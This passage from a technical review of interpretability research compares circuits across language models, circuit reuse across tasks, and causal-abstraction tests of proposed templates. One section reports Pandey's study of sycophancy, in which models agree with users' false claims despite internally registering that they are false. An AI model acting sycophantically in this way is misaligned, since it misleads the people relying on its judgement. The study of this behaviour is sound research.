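| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend to the name to copy | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

The most important type of head differed in each model. In Pythia, previous-token heads were essential. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the other name. Xu concludes that researchers should identify the circuit separately in each model, because only the method of finding it transfers between models.

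However, a type of head can be part of a circuit even if the model performs well without it. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the name to copy slightly improved accuracy. Removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name reduced accuracy to 37.6%, and on average the model then favoured the wrong name. Both groups therefore seem to contribute, as they do in GPT-2 small. The three models could follow versions of the GPT-2 template that differ in which roles have a backup. OLMo fits this explanation less well, because neither its previous-token heads nor its induction heads mattered. But GPT-2 small also has heads that detect a repeated name more directly, and Xu did not test that type on this task. The study shows that the models depend on different types of heads, but not that they follow different templates.

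In Xu's baseline, GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57% of the sentences, which is puzzling because *Interpretability in the Wild* had explained how the same model succeeds at this task. The prompts or the scoring probably differed in an important way, so we should be cautious about comparing Xu's results with the original circuit.

Other tasks showed more clearly that an attention pattern can be misleading. In the task about cities, a prompt names two people and their cities, then asks for one person's city. Xu ablated the five heads in Pythia whose attention to the correct city stood out most. Accuracy rose from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of the five also improved it. Four of these heads attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, as attention heads often do when they are otherwise inactive. When Xu excluded such heads and picked the top five from the rest, the new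 set supported the task in Pythia. The same correction failed in OLMo, where some of the heads that attended mainly to the first token were useful.

In a third task, the models had to produce a year later than a given one. Ablating five heads that attend to the given year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points and OLMo's by less than 1. In OLMo, however, the gap between the logits of right and wrong answers narrowed from 5.0 to about 3.0. The heads affected OLMo's prediction without determining it, and measuring only accuracy would have missed this effect.

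Xu says that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared both the most important type of head and the size of its effect. This makes the models sound more different than they were. OLMo and OLMoE both relied most on previous-token heads in the task about cities, with losses of 32 and 38 points. By Xu's classification, previous-token heads were the most important type in five of the 12 combinations.

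Three of those five involve OLMoE, and Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally build on previous-token heads. The evidence for this is thin. On the task about years, removing eight previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's score by 6.0 points, and removing five task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6. The task-specific heads had a slightly larger effect on the logits despite being fewer. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences may come from the random seed rather than the architecture or the data.

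### Two code models and two programming languages

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 constructs of the Python language and 57 of Rust. A construct is an element of grammar such as a loop or an import statement. For each one, Wilam wrote some prompts that used the construct and others that contained its keyword elsewhere, for instance in a comment. Let $A$ be the set of neurons active on all prompts of the first kind, and $B$ the corresponding set for the second. The concept fraction,

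$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|},$$

is the share of neurons in $A$ that respond to the construct and not merely to its keyword.

The two models largely agreed on which constructs have a high concept fraction. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the concept fraction peaked about two thirds of the way through Qwen (around layers 17 to 19 of 28) and about one fifth of the way through DeepSeek (around layers 6 to 7 of 32). For six Python constructs, including `import` and `break`, the set of active neurons also grew earlier in Qwen, which already had many in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had hardly any before layer 10.

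Wilam compared the neurons that two models used for seven Python constructs and their Rust equivalents. The overlap averaged 39% in DeepSeek and 20% in Qwen. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what networks represent but not for how they organise their computations.

The agreement on content may partly reflect the programming languages and the prompts. Wilam finds that the concept fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and both models had the same keywords. Rust's constructs also scored two to three times as high as Python's in both models, which Wilam attributes to Rust's stricter syntax. The differences in location and growth may instead come from the activation threshold. Wilam used the same threshold in every layer of both models, counting a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value. If one model's activations are generally larger, or grow faster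 from layer to layer, more of its neurons will pass this threshold regardless of what they represent.

Wilam tested the neurons' causal role only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven constructs in the main results, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly, and `break` failed because removing random neurons had a larger effect. Even the clear effects were small. Ablating the 72 neurons specific to `import` lowered the probability of the target token by about 5% more in prompts that used the construct than in those that only contained its keyword.

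The study is also less relevant to shared templates than its references to circuits suggest. It identifies sets of neurons that respond to a programming construct, but not the steps by which a model uses them to predict code. Two models can both have neurons that respond to `import` but process import statements through different steps.

### Why the same circuit might appear in different networks

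Similar architectures are one reason motifs recur. Every transformer has attention heads that can compare a token with earlier ones, so induction mechanisms form relatively easily. The training data also matters, because text contains many repeated names and phrases, and photographs show curves at every angle. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) observes that universal phenomena have become more common as developers have settled on the same best practices. If those practices cause the similarities, networks built very differently might have much less in common.

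Another possibility is that some tasks have few good solutions, so that any successful network has to arrive at one of them. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to prove a version of this. Their title refers to an earlier proposal by Cao and Yamins that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which makes any two solutions more likely to be similar. The simplest theorems apply to networks whose layers compute

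$$z_\ell = W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \varphi(z_\ell),$$

where $\varphi$ is either ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or a smooth version of it called softplus.

Yamins and Nayebi define two kinds of alignment. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if there is a matrix $T$ and a constant vector $a$ such that $z^B = Tz^A + a$ for every input in the task, and the conversion loses no information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A corresponds to a single unit in B, apart from rescaling. Only weak alignment allows B to spread the content of one of A's units over many of its own.

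By the first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units they use in the earlier layer are strongly aligned. To see why, suppose A has two units with values $z_1$ and $z_2$, and B has two units with values $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. These layers are weakly aligned, since we can calculate either pair from the other. After ReLU, A's outputs bend where $z_1$ or $z_2$ is zero, but B's bend where $z_1=-z_2$ or $z_1=z_2$. Neither the weighted sums in the next layer nor a conversion of the form $Tz+a$ can move these bends. The next layers therefore can't be weakly aligned, because that would require the units in the earlier layer to match.

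This argument works only for units whose bends affect the next layer. For a ReLU unit, some inputs must fall on each side of zero, and the next layer must give the unit's output nonzero weight. The measure of a task's difficulty is $m_\ell$, the smallest number of such units that a network with this architecture needs at layer $\ell$ to do the task well enough. If A has $d_\ell$ units there, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction $m_\ell/d_\ell$ of them have a match in B.

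A second theorem needs weak alignment only at the final layer being compared, and derives strong alignment at the layers before it. Its conditions are stricter. Each of those layers has to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant, and the weights must not belong to an exceptional set that takes up no volume in the space of possible weights. Since real networks are never perfectly aligned, Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. If $e$ is the error at final layer $s$ and is small enough, the fraction of units at layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

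$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1} L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r},$$

where $L_\ell$ limits how much the error can grow in one step back through the network. They have not calculated these limits for real architectures, but invented numbers show how quickly the guarantee can weaken. With $e=0.1$, $\theta=0.9$, 1,000 units per layer and every $L_\ell=2$, at least 98% of units match two layers back. Five layers back, the subtracted term exceeds 1 and the formula guarantees nothing.

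In transformers, strong alignment can hold inside attention heads and MLP blocks but not in the residual stream, which one can rotate without changing the network's behaviour. If two language models met the conditions, they would have matching heads and neurons, as strong universality predicts. Yamins and Nayebi go further and suggest that good performance on a hard task forces the units to match.

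The theorems don't establish that, because they assume weak alignment, not equal performance. The modular-addition networks with different seeds all gave the right answers, but no conversion of the form $Tz+a$ turns one set of frequencies into another, so the networks were not weakly aligned even at the last layer. Weak alignment is more plausible for language models, which are trained to match the probability of every possible next token. Two models with the lowest possible loss would assign the same probabilities, but actual models only approach this.

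Minimality is doubtful too. Yamins and Nayebi argue that networks probably use many of their units, since larger models keep performing better. But Xu's ablations suggest that language models have backup routes, which we would not expect in a network without redundant parts.

Some experimental results do fit the theory. Yamins and Nayebi cite Thobani and colleagues, who found that image classifiers trained from different seeds were close to weakly aligned just before each nonlinear step and less so just after it. The theory would predict this if the nonlinear steps matter to the task. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across seeds, even as their weights became more different. That result is better evidence for shared templates than for shared components.

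In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that capable systems converge on one best way of representing the world. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the world as an organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. They hypothesize that systems develop similar representations to the extent that they have similar constraints, which for a neural network include architecture, training data and objective. Image classifiers may resemble one another and human brains because researchers train them on photographs that people took, with categories that people named. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks under much more varied conditions to find out where the resemblance ends.

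They argue that if networks converged on a single optimum, the remaining differences would look like random errors, whereas many real differences are systematic, such as most standard image classifiers' reliance on texture. But they also list differences between networks with different initial weights, which are hard to explain as adaptations. Networks trained on modular addition use different frequencies because the frequencies are interchangeable, so a difference can be neither an error nor an adaptation. The hypothesis is also hard to test unless researchers say in advance which constraints matter, since almost any two networks share some constraint.

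The hypothesis and the theorems are more compatible than they first appear, because the theorems concern two solutions to the same task, while the hypothesis mostly concerns systems with different needs. The disagreement is about how often two systems are similar enough for the theorems to apply. Yamins and Nayebi think that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, while Bosch and colleagues expect only partial agreement. Xu's results can't settle this for language models. If training data were decisive, OLMo and OLMoE should depend on the same types of heads, but they did so only in the task about cities, not in the one about Mary and John.

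### Which motifs are causal templates

The induction mechanism is the strongest candidate for a causal template. Researchers have tested it by ablation in small models and by path patching in GPT-2 small. For larger models, most of the evidence is matching patterns, which make it likely that the mechanism is the same but don't establish it. Previous-token heads had large causal effects in all three of Xu's models, though on different tasks. However, a previous-token head fills only one role, and it can do so in circuits that otherwise have little in common.

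Successor heads are a recurring type of component, defined by what their weights do to a token. Xu's ablations do not establish how much the three larger models depend on them. The weights of InceptionV1 support the equivariance and union motifs well, but the evidence that other vision networks follow the same steps is weaker. The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John should for now count as an explanation of GPT-2 small only, because in larger models heads with the same attention patterns sometimes had no effect on the answer or made it worse.

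## Components that one language model reuses across tasks

A circuit that differs between models can still unify our explanations of a single model if that model uses the circuit's parts for several tasks. The founding study of such reuse is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023). They traced the circuit for indirect-object identification, the task illustrated by the sentence about Mary and John, in GPT-2 Medium and asked whether the model uses the same heads to answer questions about the colours of objects. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found the circuit in GPT-2 small, so their work also extends that finding to a second model, though one from the same family.

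### The circuit for indirect-object identification

After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The circuit finds this answer by elimination. It identifies the name that occurs twice and copies the other one, in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition. At the second "John", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "John", and an induction head attends to the word after it. Both add a signal that this name has occurred before.
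2. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. They add information there about which name, or which position, to avoid. The main ones in GPT-2 Medium are heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13.
3. Mover heads also operate at "to", where they attend to names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The inhibition heads' output changes the mover heads' queries so that they match "John" less well. The mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

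The inhibition heads can do this without any information about Mary. A head's attention to each position is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is the score for how well the query matches that position's key. Suppose a mover head would otherwise give equal scores to the three names in the sentence, and so a third of its attention to each. If inhibition lowers both scores for "John" by 2, the share for "Mary" rises to

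$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{-2}} \approx 0.79.$$

GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, 19.1, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. It attends to the second "John", and patching it changed the gap between the two names' logits more than patching any other head. GPT-2 small has negative mover heads too, but they lower the logit of the right name, so the two models use these heads differently on the same task.

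### The same heads for names and colours

In the coloured-objects task, the prompt gives one worked example, lists three new objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues chose this task because it seemed to need a similar strategy of picking one of several candidates in the text and copying it.

They found that the model again begins with duplicate-token and induction heads, which connect the object in the question with its earlier mention. Content-gatherer heads then carry information about this object to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy one of the three colours. The main difference is in the middle step, which uses the repetition to direct the mover heads' attention towards certain words, instead of away from them as in the sentence about Mary and John. When Merullo and colleagues stopped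 the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers had no effect.

Of the 32 heads found important in at least one of the two tasks, 25 (78%) were important in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head belonged only to the circuit for names, and three content-gatherer heads only to the circuit for colours. The shared heads therefore make up 86% of the names circuit and 89% of the colours circuit.

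Other tasks overlapped much less. One asked the model for a year later than a given one, and another asked for the capital of a country. Three of the 18 components in the circuit for years were also in the circuit for names, as were four of the 16 in the circuit for capitals. These overlaps are about 7% and 10%, calculated in the same way as the 78%. Both tasks rely heavily on MLP blocks, which play almost no part in the circuits for names and colours. But the four heads that the capitals task shares with the names and colours tasks are all mover heads.

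### The repair experiment

On the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all three colours and to the answer in the worked example, without favouring the wrong colours. The negative mover head was largely inactive and attended mostly to the first token of the prompt.

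Merullo and colleagues then intervened on these four heads, three in the middle layers and one in a later layer. They forced each head, at the final position, to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours. The rest of the model ran as usual.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

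The intervention introduced no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads at the wrong ones, so the higher accuracy doesn't measure what the model could do unaided. The negative mover head's contribution is also unsurprising, because the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers is bound to help.

The inhibition heads provide a better test because they work mainly through the mover heads. Given the circuit for names, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours and raise the logit of the right one more. Among questions that the model already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

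This is evidence that the two circuits share a connection between heads as well as the heads themselves, because the inhibition heads had the same effect on the mover heads in both tasks. The researchers could also use an explanation of one task to predict the results of an intervention in another. However, without the intervention, the model does not use this connection effectively when it answers questions about colours. The repair therefore shows that the connection still works when the input changes, but not that the model normally solves both tasks in the same way.

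Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model can't use its inhibition heads here because information about which object the question concerns may still be incomplete when those heads need it. The content-gatherer heads, which supply that information, are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Merullo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### General infrastructure or a reusable computation

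A model might use one component in two tasks because both require the same particular computation, or because almost everything the model does depends on that component. In the second case, the shared component doesn't mean that the model performs the two tasks in similar ways.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that earlier studies of reuse did not distinguish these possibilities. They examined five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

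They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effects of activation patching without patching each component separately. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured its effect on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

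$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on the task about as much as removing another task's circuit does. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and whole MLP blocks. In the table, consistency is the median share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit.

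| Units and method | Consistency | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks according to EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of all the MLP blocks in the model, and three were attention heads.

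One of these heads, 4.10, is an attention sink. It gave 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token and only 10% to the body of the prompt. Head 15.18 gave 74% of its attention to the body, including 34% to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect-object identification. The remaining head, 9.21, divided its attention more evenly, but in the multiple-choice tasks it attended unusually strongly to the answer labels.

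The infrastructure reading fits the attention sink and probably many of the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks store general knowledge or put tokens into a form that later layers can use, but this is a plausible guess because they did not analyse what the 14 blocks do. Head 15.18 fits the other reading better, since finding the tokens that matter to a problem could be a computation that all six tasks need. Li and Subramani measured where this head attends, using 16 prompts per task, but not what it contributes to the answer.

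A specificity gap near zero could mean that the shared components provide general support, like a power supply, or that they perform a particular computation every task requires. Ablating either kind of component would damage every task. The result does show that overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because even the circuits for addition and science questions had many components in common.

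The result also depends on the method. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of units also affects the result. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. These models have 26 such blocks, and the method selects 24 components per example, so any two sets drawn only from the blocks must share at least 22.

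This problem doesn't affect the comparison of names and colours, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in those two circuits. Overlap with the circuits for years and capitals was also low, which we would not expect if most of the 25 shared heads were needed for every task. The mover heads are the best candidates for a reusable computation, because the interventions on colours affected them predictably and they also copy answers in the capitals task.

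### Evidence from false statements and different prompts

A stronger test of the two readings would compare tasks that need a proposed computation with tasks that don't. In the preprint *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) attempted this for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. Pandey ranked the attention heads in two ways in each of twelve openly released models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The first ranking measured how much a head's output differed between users' wrong and right claims, and the second measured how much it differed between false and true statements with no user's opinion attached. Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", but the model only evaluates statements and doesn't have to lie.

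The top heads in the two rankings were largely the same. The shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% (13 of the top 15 heads) in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 heads when Pandey replaced the true and false statements with another task that required judging correctness, but fell to 5 when the new task did not. Some overlap therefore seems to be general, but most of it depends on what the tasks have in common.

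Path patching gave similar results. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, connections between heads that had a large effect in one task also had a large effect in the other, with correlations above 0.97. The same was true when the model was told to lie, although fewer of the top heads overlapped (6 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B).

When Pandey ablated Gemma-2-2B's shared heads by setting their output to zero, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads distinguish true from false in both tasks, but the model depends on them only to avoid sycophantic agreement, perhaps because other components provide the same information when it evaluates statements.

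In models with 70 billion parameters, removing the shared heads did not reliably increase sycophancy. Copying their activity from another run still had strong effects, so the heads could carry the relevant information without being the only components that do. Pandey's conclusion that models register errors and agree anyway may be right, but evidence of sharing is not enough to establish it, because the model must also use the signal as a judgement of falsehood.

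Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads that a model uses across different prompts for the same task. For example, one prompt might ask for the capital of Japan in words, while another might give "Korea: Seoul" as an example and then "Japan:". The study covered 17 simple tasks in 13 models, and its main results concern Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

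Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output describes the task. They converted each head's output into the words it would make more likely if the model used it directly to predict the next token. For the prompts about capitals, some heads produced words such as "cities". They call these lexical task heads. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. The criterion is fairly loose, since only one of a head's top ten words had to match a prepared list, and in only 10% of the prompts.

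In a more informative experiment, they averaged these heads' activity over many prompts for a task and patched it into prompts that gave only a word, such as "Japan:", and no task. Activity from prompts with instructions improved performance about as much as activity from prompts with examples. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. The heads therefore carry information about a particular task, which would not be expected if they were only general infrastructure.

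The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only part of how the model represents what to do. Yang and colleagues also cite contrary results from Davidson and colleagues, who found that the heads that produce function vectors, another internal representation of a task, were mostly different for instructions and examples. Whether the two kinds of prompt use the same components therefore depends on which part of the process we examine.

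### How one head can serve two tasks

Two tasks that share a head may still use different features of its output, because that output is a vector with many dimensions. Suppose that a head adds

$$o = a\,u + b\,v$$

to the residual stream, where $u$ and $v$ are directions at right angles to each other and each has length 1. A later component that is sensitive only to $u$ receives $u \cdot o = a$, whatever the value of $b$. Another component can receive $b$ in the same way. If one task depends on $a$ and the other on $b$, ablating the whole head would impair both tasks, but removing only the part of its output along $u$ would leave the second task intact.

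Pandey gives a possible example, in which many of the heads that respond to false claims also respond when a model agrees or disagrees with a user about a contested opinion. But the direction for opinions was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between the directions for sycophancy and false statements. Ablating the heads had small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions, so it isn't clear that the model relies on them for that task.

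The same computation can produce different features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 promotes words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Yang and colleagues describe these outputs as distinct, but both could come from one operation that describes the kind of answer required. Similarly, a mover head performs the same copying operation on "Mary" and "blue", though it writes a different vector for each. To decide whether two tasks share a computation, we have to know how a head's output depends on its input, not just whether two outputs point in the same direction.

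The same reasoning applies to MLP blocks. Two tasks can use different neurons in one block, which would explain why Li and Subramani found little task specificity in whole blocks and much more in neurons. But few neurons recurred across examples of a single task, so they do not provide a stable list of parts for that task. In Gemma-2-2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

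### One mechanism used twice

The circuits for names and colours fit a common template: detect a repetition, use it to direct attention, and copy a word. But most of the components that fill these roles are the same in both circuits, so the circuits are not two separate confirmations that language models follow this template. If we already know that head 15.14 copies whatever it attends to, finding that it copies a colour as well as a name adds little evidence that networks tend to develop such heads. The template may describe one mechanism that the model applies to two kinds of input.

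The similar arrangement doesn't count as having two independent origins, just as it wouldn't in two gene circuits descended from a common ancestor. The connection is even closer in a language model, because both tasks use the same heads. Anderson proposes this kind of reuse for regions of the brain, but there is much better evidence in the language model that the parts do the same thing in both tasks. Finding one mechanism where we expected two still unifies our explanations in Friedman's sense, since a single fact about head 15.14 helps to explain both behaviours.

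We also have to count shared components separately for each role. The tasks about names and capitals share mover heads, but the capitals task has no repeated word to detect and relies on MLP blocks to build up information about the country. The two tasks may use one copying mechanism within different larger procedures. In the comparison of names and colours, different heads fill the middle role, and they direct attention in opposite ways. The middle role is therefore the most independent part of that comparison, but also the part where the template has to be least specific.

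Larger models might contain two instances of the same mechanism within one network. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the logits in each task, and found that the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. Yet of the ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL, four acted as mover heads and one as a negative mover head in both tasks. This suggests that the model has several heads that can perform the same function and relies on different ones for different tasks. They did not trace the rest of the circuits in these models, so the earlier steps might still use the same heads.

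## How easily a template can be made to fit

A template stated in words, such as "detect a repetition, use it to direct attention, and copy a word", leaves researchers a lot of latitude to decide that a circuit fits it. Causal abstraction reduces this latitude. Researchers write the template as a small program, called the high-level model, and compare the effects of intervening on the program with those of intervening on the network.

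### Testing a template with interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that outputs the sum of three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result:

$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z.$$

To connect this high-level model to the network, the researcher needs an alignment, which assigns each of the model's variables to some part of the network. Suppose the alignment assigns $S$ to a group of neurons, $L$.

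The test is an interchange intervention, which amounts to activation patching on the high-level model and the network in parallel. Take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 7, 9). We run the high-level model on the first input but replace $S$ with its value on the second, 4 + 7 = 11, so the output changes from 6 to 14. We then run the network on the first input, but copy in the activity of $L$ from its run on the second. If $L$ holds $x+y$, the network should also output 14. If $L$ holds something else, the output should be different:

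| What $L$ holds | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 |
| $y+z$ | 1 + 7 + 9 = 17 |
| $x+z$ | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| $x+y+z$ | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

A single pair of inputs may not reveal these differences. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with (4, 5, 6) as the second input, and the first three rows would all give 12 for it. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

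If the network and the high-level model agree on every exchange, for each of the model's variables, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. The model then serves as a template, with roles in a fixed order, and the alignment records which components fill them. Two networks share the template if the same high-level model abstracts both, even if $S$ is in layer 3 of one and layer 9 of the other. The alignment is essential to the claim because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under intervention does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own group of parts, with no overlap between groups.

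We could test the induction template in the same way. Its intermediate variable is the label that a previous-token head adds at each position to record the token before it. In a text where B follows A and A later occurs again, we could change the label at B's position from A to C. If the template is right, the induction heads should stop promoting B after the second A and promote it after a C instead.

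Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested one high-level model on two real networks. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the sentences contained many quantifiers and negations. The high-level model computed the relation between corresponding phrases and combined the results step by step. A network based on the language model BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly and partly followed this structure. An LSTM, an older kind of network, answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure. A network can therefore fail to match the high-level model, but this comparison doesn't show whether the method could distinguish two networks that both do the task well but in different ways.

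### Variables spread across many neurons

A network may not keep a variable in its own set of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore extends the theory to features distributed over many neurons. The researcher applies an invertible function $\varphi$, the alignment map, to the activations of a layer. They then exchange some of the resulting coordinates between two runs and apply the inverse function to get back to ordinary activations. If $\varphi(h) = (s, r)$, where $s$ contains the coordinates for the variable and $r$ the rest, the exchange produces

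$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(s_{\text{source}},\, r_{\text{base}}).$$

Distributed alignment search finds $\varphi$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs after such exchanges match those of the high-level model. In the original method, $\varphi$ is a rotation, which changes the axes used to describe the activations but not the distances between activations.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this search to GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They compared seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable. The variable was one of the numbers in three models, the sum of two numbers in another three, and the sum of all three numbers in the last. For each layer, they looked for the variable in a 256-dimensional subspace of the activations.

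Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and in layer 11 only the full sum fitted. In the layers between, $x+y$ fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 can use $x$ but not $z$ when it processes $y$. Even $x+y$ was only partly accurate, and they concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

The model with the full sum was perfectly accurate in every layer, including those where the network had not yet added anything, because its only variable already determines the output. Exchanging that variable exchanges the answer, so any subspace that carries all the relevant information passes the test. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness, which they measure by interchange intervention accuracy, and strength, the number of inputs that models with real internal structure explain. A model that leaves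 out the intermediate steps can always get a perfect score.

### Many explanations of one small network

A high score is also less informative if rival algorithms do equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests identify a unique explanation. They distinguished two strategies. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret what it does. The other is to choose an algorithm first and then search for parts of the network that behave like its variables under intervention.

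Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or". Several combinations of simpler logic gates produce this function, such as "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted 56 equivalent formulas with up to three levels of gates.

The search that started with circuits found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, 45,543 in total, in which every neuron acted as a logic gate consistent with its activity. In the search that started with algorithms, only two were tested by hand. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they had 159 perfect alignments with the network.

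As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off at about four functions.

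These counts overstate the difficulty for templates in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The difference in location matters to someone who wants to know which components the network uses, but both explanations share the same template. A more serious problem for templates is that both algorithms Méloux and colleagues tested fitted the network perfectly.

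"Exclusive or" is also an unusually easy test. Apart from the small random noise added to the inputs, it has only four possible inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs for interchange interventions. Adding three numbers from 1 to 10 has 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a wrong algorithm has far more chances to fail. Networks with several functions have fewer explanations, which fits this reasoning. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

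They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve this, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control one network, but it doesn't support a claim that networks share a template. If one network fits templates P and Q while another fits Q and R, Q is compatible with both, but we have no evidence that either uses it. The dispute over networks trained on permutations may be an example.

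### When the alignment map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted alignment maps the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
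- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
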